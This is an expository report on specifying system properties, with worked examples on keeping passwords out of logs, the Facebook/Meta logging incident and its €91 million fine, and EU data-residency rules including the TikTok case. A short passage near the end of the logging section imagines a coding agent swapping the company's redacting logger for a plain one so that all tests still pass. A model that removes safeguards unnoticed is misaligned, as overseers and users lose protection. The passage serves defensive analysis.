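# Specifying the properties a system must keep while leaving its implementation open

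## What a property specification fixes and what it leaves open

A property specification lists the conditions that every acceptable version of a program must meet, without saying how to meet them. Examples are "passwords never appear in the logs" and "customers' personal data stays in the European Union". Whoever writes the program chooses everything else, including the algorithms, the database and the layout of the code. Engineers have worked this way for decades, and so have legislators, who tend to require that personal data be protected without specifying which database to use. Now a language model often writes the program and makes the open choices in seconds, so the question of how much to specify in advance comes up every time someone asks a model for code.

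*Designing Specifications* (2025), a reading for MIT's course on software construction, treats a specification as a test that any given program either satisfies or does not. The specification therefore defines a set of acceptable programs among all possible programs. One specification is stronger than another if the programs that satisfy it form a strict subset of those that satisfy the other.

A program must satisfy every property in its specification, so adding a property shrinks the set of acceptable programs unless the existing properties already imply it. If two properties contradict each other, no program can satisfy the specification.

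### Eighteen login services

Suppose a company wants a login service and has left three choices open. The database can be in Frankfurt, Dublin or Virginia. The log can record each login request in full, including the password, or with the password removed. The service can hash passwords with Argon2, bcrypt or unsalted MD5.

A hash function turns a password into a string that is hard to reverse, so the service never has to store the password itself. Argon2 and bcrypt are deliberately slow and mix a random value, called a salt, into each password, so a thief who steals the table must attack each entry separately and slowly. MD5 is very fast, and if it is used without a salt, two users with the same password get the same entry and one precomputed list of common passwords opens many accounts at once.

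Three sites, three hashes and two logging styles make 18 designs. The company now states its conditions one after another.

| Conditions stated | Designs remaining |
|---|---|
| none | 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 |
| no credential logging | 3 × 3 × 1 = 9 |
| no credential logging; data stays in the EU | 2 × 3 × 1 = 6 |
| both of these, and password hashes are salted and slow | 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 |

Suppose the company stops adding conditions after the EU one. All six remaining designs keep passwords out of the log and data in the EU, but two of them, one in Frankfurt and one in Dublin, store passwords as unsalted MD5 hashes. Nobody at the company wanted those two designs, yet they meet the specification because no condition excludes them.

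Leaving a choice undetermined is called underspecification, and the six designs include a deliberate case and an accidental one. The company knew it had sites in both Frankfurt and Dublin and was content with either, so it left the choice of site open on purpose. It left the choice of hashing open because it never thought about it. The specification mentions neither choice, so a programmer who reads its two conditions cannot tell which choice was left open deliberately. A careful author can write the freedom down ("any site in the EU will do"), but only for choices the author has thought of.

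MIT illustrates the deliberate kind with a function that finds a value in a list and returns its position. If the value appears more than once and the specification accepts any of its positions, a search from the front and a search from the back both comply but return different answers. Both programs are deterministic. The programmer chooses between them when writing the code, and callers must not rely on either answer.

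Computer Things' newsletter essay *What is a "Specification"?* (2021) gives a small example of the accidental kind. A function called Max should return the largest number in a list, but the only stated condition is that it must return 3 when given 1, 3 and 2. A program that returns the largest distance from zero passes this test, but returns 5 for the list −5, 2. More tests would exclude more such programs, but "there's always stuff you didn't rule out". The essay then gives a general condition in logic (the result is a member of the set, and no member is larger), but acknowledges in a footnote that this is also incomplete because it does not cover the empty set. If even a specification of "maximum" has a gap, a specification of a login service will have many. The example of the 18 designs is unrealistic in this respect, because someone listed its choices beforehand and nobody has such a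 list for a real service.

### Properties of a single run

So far, this report has treated a program as a point in a space of programs. Defining "no credential logging" precisely requires looking at what a program does when it runs. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) model a run as an infinite sequence of states, each produced from the previous one by a single indivisible step. Such a sequence is called a trace. They treat a run that ends as repeating its last state forever. They define a property as a set of traces, and a program has the property if every trace it can produce is in that set.

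They then separate two sorts of property. A safety property rules out some bad thing. Formally, P is a safety property if every trace outside P has a finite prefix that no continuation can bring back into P. For the login service, "no log record ever contains a submitted password" is a safety property. The service violates it as soon as it writes such a record, and nothing later undoes the violation, even deleting the log. "No personal record goes to a machine outside the EU" is another safety property.

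A liveness property requires that some good thing eventually happens. Formally, any finite beginning of an execution can be continued so that the whole execution satisfies the property. An example is "Every login attempt eventually gets an answer", the general form of which Alpern and Schneider call guaranteed service. A service that has left an attempt unanswered for ten minutes has not violated this property, because it may still answer later.

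A service that never starts can satisfy a specification that contains only safety properties. It writes no passwords to any log and moves no data out of the EU, so it meets both of the company's conditions. The specification must also state that users can log in. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property of traces is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so these two kinds are enough. The safety part of a property P is the smallest safety property that contains P. The liveness part contains all traces except those that are in the safety part but not in P. It is a liveness property because any opening stretch of a trace can continue into it. If the stretch has a continuation in P, that continuation is also in the liveness part. If it has none, all its continuations are outside the safety part and therefore in the liveness part.

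Separating safety from liveness properties is useful because they require different proofs. To prove a safety property, one shows that some condition holds at the start and that every step preserves it. One usually proves a liveness property by finding a quantity that decreases with each step and cannot decrease forever.

### Properties of all runs together

Some requirements do not fit this scheme because they cannot be judged one run at a time. For example, a service agreement might require that the mean response time over all runs of the login service be at most one second. A run with a five-second response may be acceptable if such runs are rare. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, handle such requirements by modeling a system as the set of all its traces and defining a hyperproperty as a set of such sets.

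A hyperproperty is a specification viewed as a set of acceptable programs, with each program represented by all its possible traces. A trace property is the special case in which a program is acceptable exactly when each of its traces is acceptable on its own. Neither can express a requirement about a program's internals that doesn't affect its traces, such as how the code is divided into modules.

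Noninterference, which loosely means that changing a secret changes nothing an observer can see, is the hyperproperty with the longest history in security. Researchers at SRI, a research institute in California, developed the theory, which gave a formal basis for military systems holding data at several levels of classification. The version by Goguen and Meseguer that Clarkson and Schneider formalise requires that deleting every command from users with high clearance would not change anything that users with low clearance observe.

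In the login service example, the observer is an employee who reads the log, and the secret is Alice's password. Noninterference requires the logs to be identical in two runs that differ only in the password Alice registers and logs in with, such as "tulip" in one and a random string of twelve characters in the other. A service that logs the length of each password violates this requirement, because one log has a 5 where the other has a 12. It still keeps the safety property above, because it never writes a password to the log. Neither log shows the leak on its own, so detecting it requires comparing the two.

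Anyone who states such a property must specify which observer and which secret it concerns. Total noninterference would make a login service impossible, because a person who types a guess must learn whether it was right, and that reveals something about the stored password.

Two-run properties are harder to check than one-run properties, but it can be done. Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty *k*-safety if *k* finite traces are always enough to demonstrate a violation, and they prove that any such hyperproperty reduces to an ordinary safety property of *k* copies of the program running side by side. For the log, this means proving that two copies of the service, run with different passwords and the same public inputs, always produce the same log. The reduction does not work for the bound on mean response time. No finite collection of runs refutes that bound, because enough quick runs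 could still bring the mean down, however slow the runs seen so far.

The last definition is refinement, the relation between a specification and a more detailed one that replaces it. Clarkson and Schneider say that one specification refines another if it permits no behaviour that the other forbids. Programmers refine a rough description into running code in steps, each of which removes some possibilities and adds none. For example, choosing Dublin and Argon2 refines "an EU site and a salted, slow hash". Refinement preserves trace properties, because any subset of an acceptable set of traces is also acceptable. It can break some hyperproperties, so a correct compiler can produce a program that leaks information.

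A single function is usually specified by a contract, which states what the function may assume when called (the precondition) and what it must guarantee on return (the postcondition). MIT gives the rule that a new contract can safely replace an old one if it assumes no more than the old one did and guarantees no less on every input the old one covered. A contract for a search that may assume the value occurs exactly once can be replaced by one that assumes it occurs at least once, and this in turn by one that also requires the lowest position. The search from the back satisfies the first two contracts and fails the last. A contract that assumes nothing and requires any position, or −1 if the value is missing, accepts more inputs than the lowest-position contract but guarantees less about some of them, so neither can safely replace the other.

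### What a monitor can enforce

Writing a property down does not make a program obey it. One way to enforce it is to run the program under a monitor, which watches each step and halts the program before it takes a forbidden one. Firewalls and the parts of an operating system that guard files work this way. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) identifies which properties a monitor can enforce when it can observe only the current run and has no information about what the program will do next or would have done on other inputs.

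The monitor observes only one run, so the policy must be one that each run satisfies or violates on its own. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor cannot let a run continue if it is unacceptable so far, even if a later step could make it acceptable. The monitor must also reject any unacceptable run after finitely many steps. Policies that meet these requirements are safety properties. The monitor can therefore enforce the rule about passwords in the log and the rule about EU machines, but not "every attempt eventually gets an answer" or noninterference.

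Schneider describes such monitors as small automata. His standard example is the rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The automaton has two states, "no file read" and "file read", and moves from the first to the second when the program reads a file. The second state has no transition for sending, so the monitor halts the program if it tries to send.

A monitor that can only stop the program cannot enforce every safety property. "Nobody waits more than two seconds for an answer" is a safety property because a violation happens at a definite moment and cannot be undone. But the monitor cannot prevent the violation by stopping the program, since time keeps passing. Schneider points out that a monitor can enforce the limit if it is measured in the program's own steps instead of seconds.

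A monitor can also get around this result by enforcing a stricter safety property that implies the desired one. For example, to keep information about passwords out of the log, it could forbid the service from logging anything after it has read a password. This would work, but it would also discard most of the records that make a log useful. Later researchers showed that monitors that can insert and suppress actions, as well as halt a program, can enforce some properties beyond safety.

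The result also assumes that the monitor sees every relevant step. A program may have many ways to send a message, and Schneider warns that some of them are deep inside the program. Whoever writes the rule has to find them all and count each one as sending, which requires the detailed knowledge of the implementation that the property was supposed to make unnecessary.

The same ideas have lately come back in work on software agents. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, consider applications in which language models choose the actions at run time, so that nobody can list the possible courses of events beforehand. They propose to attach to each application a behavioural envelope, which they define as the permitted subset of all traces:

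E = {τ ∈ T : Permitted(τ) = 1}

T is the set of all conceivable traces, and a trace τ records the agents' actions, the changing arrangement of agents and tools, and the outcomes of human reviews. A sample specification limits the coordinating agent to 25 tool calls and three sub-agents, limits the whole job to one dollar and 180 seconds, and requires a person's approval before any agent writes a note. The agents decide how to do the work. Software between the agents and their tools checks each proposed action and allows it, blocks it, cleans it up or passes it to a human.

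Because this definition judges traces one at a time, an envelope can contain the company's rules about logs and regions but cannot express noninterference. Luo and Leon-Garcia note two other limits. An application can stay inside its envelope and still fail at its task, and the software can enforce the envelope only for constraints that it can evaluate reliably. Budgets and lists of permitted tools are easy to check, but judging whether an outgoing message contains sensitive data may take a trained classifier or another language model, and Luo and Leon-Garcia count such checks as probabilistic.

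Monitoring is one check among several. Khachaturov (2026), in *Reliable Software and Security Engineering with Unreliable Tools*, a Cambridge lecture, ranks others by cost and reliability, from guidelines and code review at the bottom to mathematical proof at the top. The checks that matter for generated code are these:

- A prompt instruction ("never log passwords") makes it likelier that a model will comply, and guarantees nothing.
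- A test runs the program on chosen inputs, or on hundreds of random ones in the variant known as property-based testing, and vouches only for the paths those inputs took.
- A static analysis reads the code without running it and looks, for instance, for a route from the password field to a logging call.
- A type system lets the compiler refuse whole classes of mistakes: if passwords have a type of their own that the logging function does not accept, code that passes one to it will not compile.
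- A proof covers every possible run, at very high cost, and shows that the code matches the specification, which may itself be wrong.

Static analyses, type systems and proofs work on the program's text and can support conclusions about all its runs, so Schneider's limit does not apply to them. They are the natural place to look for evidence of noninterference.

### Why leave anything open

A specification that describes results rather than steps is usually shorter and easier to understand, and MIT recommends this style almost without exception. It also avoids promises that nobody meant to make. If the list search is described as a function that "goes down" the list until it finds the value, callers may conclude that they will always get the lowest position and write code that breaks when somebody reverses the search. When the specification includes only the promises callers need, the implementer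 can later make the program faster or clearer, or replace the whole approach after finding a bug, without asking anybody's permission. The company can move its database from Frankfurt to Dublin, or switch from bcrypt to Argon2, and still satisfy every condition it wrote down.

The opposing argument starts from the two MD5 designs. People write down only some of their requirements, and the rest stay unstated until a program violates them. Khachaturov lists performance, usability and security against unknown attacks among the properties that are difficult or impossible to formalise. An experienced programmer fills many of these gaps, knowing for example that nobody wants unsalted MD5, and this makes the specification look better than it is. Reviewers can also catch a bad choice if they notice that a choice was made. Khachaturov doubts that they will do so for generated code, because the amount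 of code grows very fast while reviewers' attention does not, and they begin to skim.

Both arguments seem partly right, and they concern different choices. Freedom is valuable when the author would accept any outcome, but dangerous when the author has an unstated preference. Stating more conditions reduces that danger, but each one takes effort and removes some freedom. Experiments on coding models suggest that the amount of detail also matters in less obvious ways.

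A request in ordinary language leaves far more open than source code does. Source code also leaves some details open. A C programmer who asks for a block of memory gets at least the requested size, but doesn't choose the address, and the compiler decides which values to keep in which registers. But the language definition specifies what the program must do, and compiler writers can test their compilers against it. English has no such definition. A service can satisfy the request "Write a login service" whether or not it locks an account after five wrong guesses, and whether its password-reset links expire in an hour or work forever. Customers and attackers will notice these differences. Even a model that never made a programming error would have to choose among these behaviours, and unless it reports its choices, the person who asked for the service learns of them by reading the code or running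 into the consequences.

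## Keeping passwords out of logs

A login service can hash every password correctly and still write unhashed passwords to a log, because they can reach the log without passing through the hashing code. Between May 2018 and March 2019, GitHub, Twitter and Facebook each announced that their systems had done this.

GitHub stored its users' passwords as bcrypt hashes. But it told users by email that a recent bug had recorded the plain password in an internal log whenever somebody started a password reset, according to SecurityWeek's *GitHub Exposed Passwords of Some Users*. GitHub found the bug in a regular audit and said it affected a "small number" of people. It also told them that the exposure was purely internal, according to *Plaintext passwords accidentally recorded in internal Github logs*, a notice from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

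Twitter made a similar announcement in the same week, but asked all of its more than 300 million users to change their passwords. According to *Twitter urges users to change 'unmasked' passwords* (2018), the company's chief technology officer, Parag Agrawal, wrote that a bug had put passwords in an internal log "before completing the hashing process". Twitter did not disclose how many passwords were in the log or how long they had been there. Its investigation had found no sign of a breach or misuse, according to the security news site Krebs on Security (2018).

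Facebook's case was larger, and a regulator spent years on it. In its announcement, *Keeping Passwords Secure* (Canahuati, 2019), the company estimated that it would notify hundreds of millions of users of Facebook Lite, a version of the app for slow connections, tens of millions of other Facebook users, and tens of thousands of Instagram users. A month later the company raised the Instagram figure to millions.

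Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2024), which supervises Facebook (now Meta) in the EU, reports that a security engineer searching error logs on 7 January 2019 found a small set of readable passwords, which the service had been recording since an update on 12 December 2018. On 31 January the same engineer found a far larger set. It came from a code change in November 2018 and accounted for about 85% of the EU users' passwords that the company eventually found in its logs. Facebook told the regulator on 21 March, 49 days after the larger discovery, because a journalist was about to publish the story.

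EU law gives companies 72 hours to report such a breach. Meta argued that no breach had occurred, because its investigation found no sign that anyone had abused the passwords. The Data Protection Commission rejected this and fined the company €91 million: €8 million for failing to report the larger incident in time, €8 million for failing to document the two incidents, and €75 million for inadequate security.

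Nothing was wrong with how these companies stored passwords for checking logins. Facebook, for example, used salted hashes made with scrypt, a deliberately slow function, and had a policy against storing plain passwords anywhere. The people who broke this policy agreed with it, but it was hard to follow.

### What counts as logging a password

"Never log passwords" can mean at least three things. Here, "password" means whatever a user types into the password field, right or wrong. Wrong entries should be protected too, since they are often misspellings of the right password or the user's password for another site.

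- **String rule:** no log record contains the password as a run of characters.
- **Derivation rule:** no log record contains a value that the program computed from the password.
- **Same-log rule:** changing the password changes nothing in the log. This is noninterference, with the reader of the log as the observer.

The following function writes six log entries that separate these readings.

```python
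def login(form):
    user, pw = form["user"], form["password"]
    log.info("form: %s", form)
    log.info("credential: %s", b64encode(pw.encode()))
    log.info("digest: %s", sha256(pw.encode()).hexdigest())
    try:
        raw = pw.encode("ascii")
    except UnicodeEncodeError as err:
        log.info("bad input: %s", err)
        return False
    ok = verify(user, raw)
    log.info("ok=%s", ok)
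    if not ok:
        log.info("login failed for %s", user)
    return ok
```

If Alice types "tulip" as her password, the "form" entry prints it along with everything else she submitted, so the entry violates even the string rule. This mistake is easy to make because the logging statement refers only to a form. Meta told the Data Protection Commission that in the vast majority of cases its logged passwords were part of a larger string of data, and that nobody had known the system was receiving or logging them.

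The string rule permits the "credential" entry, which contains `dHVsaXA=`. This is "tulip" in Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse without a key. The rule also permits the "digest" entry, although unsalted SHA-256 protects a common password little better than unsalted MD5 does.

The "bad input" entry appears only if the password contains a character outside the basic English set. If Alice types "tülip", Python's error message includes the character it could not encode, `\xfc` (its code for ü), and its position, 1, counting from zero. The log now reveals one character of her password and its position, and the string rule still permits this. Other errors reveal the entire input, such as the one Python raises when a service uses `int` to convert a numeric PIN and the user has typed a letter.

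The string rule also forbids harmless entries. If a user chooses "2026" as a password, every log record dated that year contains it. If Alice's password is "alice", the service cannot log her username.

The derivation rule excludes the encoding, the digest and the error message. Its trouble is that it depends on how somebody wrote the code. The function above records a failed login twice, once by printing the variable `ok` and once by printing a fixed sentence inside an `if`. Both entries give the reader the same information. But the program computed `ok` from the password, and it did not compute the words "login failed" from anything, so the rule forbids the first entry and permits the second. The same gap permits something much worse:

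```python
for letter in ascii_lowercase:
    if pw.startswith(letter):
        log.info("starts with " + letter)
```

The log reveals the password's first letter, even though each `letter` comes from the alphabet and no character is copied from the password. A longer loop could reveal the rest. Security researchers call this an implicit flow. Extending the derivation rule to cover everything inside a branch that depends on the password would forbid most of what a login service does after checking a password. The existing rule already forbids some harmless logging, such as `0 * len(pw)`, which is always zero.

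The same-log rule correctly forbids the loop and permits the zero, because it depends only on the log. But it also forbids the two entries that record a failed login, which every service needs so that its staff can notice when somebody is guessing passwords.

### Why the strictest rule needs an exception

In the earlier example of noninterference, both of Alice's logins succeed, so both logs can be the same. If she instead registers "tulip" in both runs but types "tulip" in one and "daisy" in the other, one login succeeds and the other fails, so any log that records the result must differ between the runs.

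The remedy is to state which piece of information may reach the log. Let *s* be the registered password, *p* the typed one, *x* everything else that affects the run, and *L*(*x*, *s*, *p*) the resulting log. The same-log rule requires *L*(*x*, *s*, *p*) = *L*(*x*, *s*′, *p*′) for all passwords. The version with an exception requires this only if both logins succeed or both fail. Security researchers call such a permitted release declassification.

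| Log entry | String rule | Derivation rule | Same-log rule | Same-log rule, outcome excepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| whole form | forbids | forbids | forbids | forbids |
| Base64 of password | permits | forbids | forbids | forbids |
| SHA-256 digest | permits | forbids | forbids | forbids |
| error message with one character | permits | forbids | forbids | forbids |
| `ok=False` | permits | forbids | forbids | permits |
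| fixed text "login failed" | permits | permits | forbids | permits |

The exception must cover only whether the password the user typed was right. A broader exception, such as "The log may contain results of `verify`", would let a program call `verify` on every word in a dictionary and log each answer, which would reveal any password in the dictionary.

Log records usually carry a time and often a random session number, so even two runs with the same password produce different logs. That is why *x* must include the clock and the random numbers, and the comparison must hold them fixed. A service that rejects new passwords for being too short needs another exception if it logs the reason. Facebook checks whether its users' passwords appear in published collections of stolen credentials, as Canahuati describes. A log entry recording such a match would help protect the account, but it would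 also depend on the password.

All of these rules also fail to cover the case where someone types their password into the username field, as people sometimes do. If the password is "tulip", the service logs "login failed for tulip" without breaking any rule, because each rule defines the secret as the contents of the password field. A company that cares about this case could leave unknown usernames out of its failed-login records, though this would make attacks somewhat harder to investigate.

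The version with the stated exception seems to be the right target for most companies. It is also the hardest to check, and the common methods only approximate easier rules. Taint analysis and secret types approximate the derivation rule, while redaction and log scanning approximate the string rule. By the time Facebook finished its repairs in 2019, it was using some version of all four methods.

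### Taint analysis

A logging rule has to hold everywhere a program writes a log record, and those places are hard to list in a large program. In *The Security Feature Location Problem*, Hermann, Berger and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in Traccar, an open-source GPS tracking system with about 77,000 lines of Java. Its user permission checks are in 66 places across 24 files. They point out that finding one check does not show whether every path to the data has one.

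Taint analysis searches those paths by machine. It goes through the program's text in four steps:

1. Mark the expressions where secrets enter, such as `form["password"]`, as sources.
2. Mark the logging calls as sinks.
3. Follow each marked value through assignments, function calls and string operations, and mark whatever the program builds from it.
4. Report every route by which a marked value reaches a sink.

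CodeQL, GitHub's tool for querying source code, has a query for clear-text logging of sensitive data that works this way. The query has to infer which data is sensitive, and it relies heavily on names. It treats a variable called `password` as a source of sensitive data. It may also raise a false alarm over `password_min_length`, and it misses a password stored in a field called `k2`.

Whoever configures the tool faces a similar choice with container objects, between missed leaks and false alarms. In the login function above, an analysis that marks only the `password` field may miss the log entry that prints the whole form. If it marks the whole form instead, it will also report a leak when the service logs the username, which came from the same form.

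This method leaves the programmer nearly all design freedom, because the analysis works on whatever code it is given. The tool must be told which functions write to logs, so it can miss a leak through an unfamiliar logging library until somebody describes that library to it. Most such analyses do not follow implicit flows, so they would miss the loop that spells out the password. For the same reason, they raise no false alarm about the fixed "login failed" message, though they have not established that it is safe. They also tend to lose track of a value when one program sends it to another over a network or stores it in a database.

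Facebook already used automated code analysis in 2018, including Zoncolan, a well-regarded tool it had built itself. After the incidents, it extended Zoncolan to more of its platforms and added rules to a tool that examines all new code, to better detect code that might log passwords. It is unclear from the Data Protection Commission's account whether the earlier analysis examined the faulty code and missed the leak, or never examined that code. A company that wants to rely on automated analysis should check which of its programs the analysis covers.

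### Secret types

A programmer can also make a password hard to print. Instead of an ordinary string, the program wraps it in an object whose printed form is a placeholder:

```python
class Secret:
    def __init__(self, value):
        self._value = value
    def __repr__(self):
        return "Secret(***)"
    def reveal(self):
        return self._value
```

If the form holds the password as a `Secret`, logging the whole form prints `Secret(***)` instead of "tulip". A programmer also can't log the password's Base64 encoding or digest by accident, because `Secret` has no `encode` method and Python raises an error. To get the characters, the programmer has to call `reveal()`. In a language with compile-time type checking, the compiler can reject code that treats a `Secret` as a string.

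With the wrapper, a reviewer can search the code for `reveal` and examine the few places that come up, instead of examining every logging statement and working out what might be in each variable. The login service should have about two such places, one where it checks a password and one where it sets a new one.

The password can still leak before it is wrapped and after it is unwrapped. Before the program creates the `Secret`, the password arrives as ordinary bytes in a web request, and the web framework may log that request before any of the company's own code runs. After `reveal()`, the hashing library has the password as a plain string and can include it in an error message. The wrapper also doesn't remove copies of the password from memory, which is a separate problem from logging.

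False alarms stop safe code from compiling or running until somebody changes it. A library that expects a string won't accept a `Secret`, so the programmer must unwrap the password before passing it in, even if the library is safe. This is irritating, but it happens once, while the programmer is writing the code, and the unwrapping is visible in the source.

The method leaves programmers less design freedom than taint analysis does. A programmer whose code meets the behavioral requirement "Passwords never reach the log" may still have to rewrite it to meet "Every function that handles a password takes a `Secret`", which constrains data types and function signatures. In return, the company gets a rule that a compiler or a text search can help to check.

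Facebook adopted a similar idea for Facebook Lite. The server now encrypts each password on arrival, before the service can pass it on or log it, so later code handles only the encrypted form. If a bug logs that form, the service violates the derivation rule, but anyone reading the log learns little without the key.

### Redaction in the logger

Redaction removes passwords from each log record before it is stored, without changing the code that writes the record. The simplest method uses a search pattern to replace everything between `password=` and the next space with asterisks. This catches `password=tulip` but misses `pwd=tulip` and `{"password": "tulip"}`. If the password contains a space, as in `password=tulip rose`, the filter leaves "rose" in the log. A broader pattern catches more of these cases but also damages more harmless records, for example by blanking the useful part of "password: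 must have at least 12 characters".

A redactor is a monitor that changes a program's actions instead of halting it. If it receives the current password along with each record, it can enforce the string rule for that password exactly, but if the password is "2026", it will also blank the year in dates. Without the password, it must identify likely passwords by their labels and format. In both cases, every record must pass through the redactor, as with any monitor.

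Facebook's redactor failed on that last requirement. The redactor, which Facebook called a sanitisation framework, ran on its core servers. Facebook told the Data Protection Commission that the code "removes likely occurrences of specified data from known data structures" before logging. Unlike the main app, Facebook Lite ran most of its logic on separate Lite servers to reduce the load on old phones, and those servers communicated with the core servers. Under the design, sensitive data was not to be logged until it reached the core servers, where the framework would clean it. The code change of November 2018 caused passwords to be logged directly from the Lite servers, so those records never went through the framework.

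Meta told the regulator that software bugs had caused the logging and that the missing redaction had only failed to stop it. It pointed to its other protections, including engineer training, code review, limits on employee access, automatic deletion and the security reviews that eventually found the passwords. It argued that the discovery showed the system as a whole worked, and it warned the regulator against demanding perfect security.

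The regulator agreed that the law does not demand perfection. But it distinguished measures that act before a password becomes readable from those that act afterwards, and noted that the latter had taken three months to find and fix the larger leak. Training and careful coding did act beforehand, but they prevent bugs, while redaction limits the damage from bugs that get through. The regulator also relied on Meta's own description of redaction as standard practice in the industry. After the incident, Meta built an equivalent framework for the Lite servers, which showed that it could have done so earlier.

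The GDPR articles at issue require security "appropriate to the risk" and mention neither logs nor redaction, so on paper Meta was free to choose its measures. But the decision found that appropriate measures "included the application of a sanitisation framework to the Facebook Lite server", which names both a mechanism and the machine it should have run on. Meta could fairly complain that it learned this only after the event, but its own design already depended on a redaction step, and nothing ensured that every record passed through it. If the design had stated "no component writes a log record except through the redactor", engineers could have checked the Lite servers against it in 2018. The short rule about passwords does not imply this requirement, which concerns the program's structure.

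Redaction lets programmers log what they like and organise their code however they like, provided they use the approved logger. This is a strong argument for redaction at a company with thousands of engineers. But a single component that doesn't use that logger can write millions of people's passwords to the logs.

### Scanning stored logs

The last method places no restriction on the code. A tool searches existing logs for passwords, and people remove any it finds, then look for the code that caused each leak.

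Facebook's search for logged passwords in February 2019 took about a month and combined an upgraded detection tool with manual review of the results. It found passwords in about 109 data tables. Of these, 57 were open to any employee with a legitimate business reason, and 54 of those had been accessed by at least one employee. Investigators then read about 118,000 queries, made by around 3,850 employees, that had returned some kind of user data, and reported no evidence of misuse. Records of who had queried what existed for 96.4% of the sources, so the finding does not cover the rest.

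Passwords are hard to search for because they can be any string, including an ordinary word such as "tulip", whereas many access keys for online services have a fixed length or a recognisable prefix. A scanner that reported every possible password would report most of the log, and one that looked only for labels such as "password" would miss unlabelled passwords. Meta said its search had found passwords in obscure places with nothing to mark them as passwords, and claimed "reasonable confidence" that it had found them all.

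Engineers can avoid this problem by using a test account. They log in with a long random password that appears nowhere else, then search every log for that string and its common encodings and hashes. A match is almost certainly a real leak. They would need a separate test for password resets, where GitHub's bug was.

When a scan finds a password in the logs, the service has already violated the rule. Deleting the record does not undo the violation, but it shortens the time in which somebody can misuse the password. Facebook automatically deleted most of the affected data after 30 or 90 days, and it estimated that about 98% of the logged Lite passwords were in data sets with a retention limit of 90 days or less.

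Scanning is therefore best used as a check on the other methods. When Facebook's detection tools find something that redaction missed, its engineers improve the redaction. The company also created a scanner called Leeks for data from the Lite servers.

### Generated code and the two kinds of log flaw

Anyone looking for evidence on how often coding models break this rule has to distinguish two flaws with similar names. The Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software flaws, lists writing secrets to a log as CWE-532 and log injection as CWE-117. Log injection occurs when a program copies a user's text into a log without neutralising special characters, so that an attacker can forge records. For example, if a user entered the name "alice", a line break and then "login ok for admin", the log would seem to show that an administrator had logged in.

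The fixes for log injection and logged passwords have little in common. Removing line breaks from a logged password prevents it from being used to forge log entries but leaves it readable. Redacting the password doesn't stop an attacker from forging entries through the username. A model's failure rate on log injection is therefore no evidence of how often it logs secrets.

Hermann and colleagues argue that coding agents make scattered security code harder to keep track of, partly because agents can easily remove pieces of it. They argue this without measuring how often it happens, but the password rule shows how such a removal could go unnoticed. Suppose an agent tidies up the login service and replaces the company's logger with a standard one that has no redaction. The service still accepts correct passwords and rejects wrong ones, so every test of those functions passes. Searching the logs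 for the test account's random password would expose the change after that account's first login, but only if the search is among the tests the agent must pass.

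## Keeping data within a region

The login company's second condition was that customers' personal data stays in the European Union. This has at least four readings:

- **Storage:** every lasting copy of the data is on a disk in the region.
- **Processing:** every server that handles the data, even for a moment, is in the region.
- **Access:** nobody outside the region can read the data.
- **Jurisdiction:** no court or government outside the region can force anyone to hand the data over.

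A system can satisfy some of these and break others. Suppose the customer database is in Frankfurt.

| Arrangement | Storage | Processing | Access | Jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a European company owns the servers, and all its staff are in the EU | met | met | met | met |
| the same, plus a server in Virginia that checks logins for fraud and keeps nothing | met | broken | met | doubtful |
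| the same as the first, plus an engineer in Singapore who can open customer records | met | met | broken | doubtful |
| the same as the first, but an American cloud provider owns the servers | met | met | met | doubtful |

In the table, only work done on servers counts as processing. The engineer in Singapore loads each record into the memory of a laptop there. If that counts as processing, the third arrangement violates the processing reading of the requirement too.

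A jurisdiction requirement cannot be expressed as a condition on the program's behaviour, because it depends on who owns the servers and who holds the encryption keys. The US CLOUD Act of 2018, for example, lets US authorities demand data that a provider controls, wherever the provider keeps it. Two companies could therefore run the same program on identical servers in the same Frankfurt building, with the same possible traces, and only one of them might satisfy the requirement.

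### Localisation laws and transfer rules

Data-localisation laws require companies to keep data, or at least a copy of it, inside a country. In 2018, India's central bank ordered payment companies to store payment data only in India. It later explained that they could process payments abroad if they deleted the foreign copy and brought the data back within a day. Russia's 2015 law initially required companies to record citizens' data in a Russian database before sending copies abroad, so a system could comply while keeping copies in several other countries.

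The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, does not require data to stay in Europe. It restricts transfers to "third countries", meaning those outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The overriding requirement, according to the Irish High Court judge Mulcahy (2025), in *[2025] IEHC 619*, is that the data gets protection there equivalent to what it would have in the EU. The law offers three routes:

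- Under Article 45, the European Commission can decide that a country's protection is adequate. By May 2025 it had done so for 15 countries and territories, including Japan, the UK and the US, but not China.
- Under Article 46, a company can provide its own safeguards. It usually signs standard contractual clauses, a text from the Commission that commits the recipient to European standards.
- Article 49 allows exceptions, for example when a person has explicitly consented after learning of the risks.

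The login company's condition is therefore stricter than the law in one respect, since the GDPR might well permit the database in Virginia. If the condition covers only storage, it is also weaker than the law in another respect, because storing the records in Frankfurt does not make it lawful for an engineer in another country to read them.

### TikTok and remote access from China

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2025) examined TikTok's handling of European users' data between July 2020 and May 2023. TikTok stored the data in Singapore and the United States, and employees of related companies in China read some of it remotely to help develop and maintain the platform. TikTok told the regulator that it kept none of this data on servers in China. If so, the system satisfied the requirement "keep the data out of China" as a rule about storage, but the regulator treated the remote access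 as a transfer to China.

Mondaq's *TikTok案之后，中企出海欧洲数据跨境合规如何破局*, a Chinese-language commentary on the later court ruling, gives the technical reason: remote viewing can load data into the memory and caches of a machine in China, where an employee can examine and analyse it. The GDPR counts this as processing even if the machine never saves the data.

TikTok relied on standard contractual clauses, which bind the companies that sign them but not the Chinese state. It accepted this, and that Chinese law did not protect data as EU law does. Its assessment listed Chinese laws that differed from EU standards, including those on counter-espionage and national intelligence. But TikTok argued that Chinese authorities could not compel anyone to disclose data stored outside China, even if staff in China could open it. Its barrister repeated this argument when the appeal opened in March 2026, according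 to The Irish Times' *TikTok challenge to DPC privacy breach finding opens before High Court* (2026). A law professor who gave evidence for the regulator disagreed with the argument, and two experts on Chinese law who gave evidence for TikTok disagreed with the professor.

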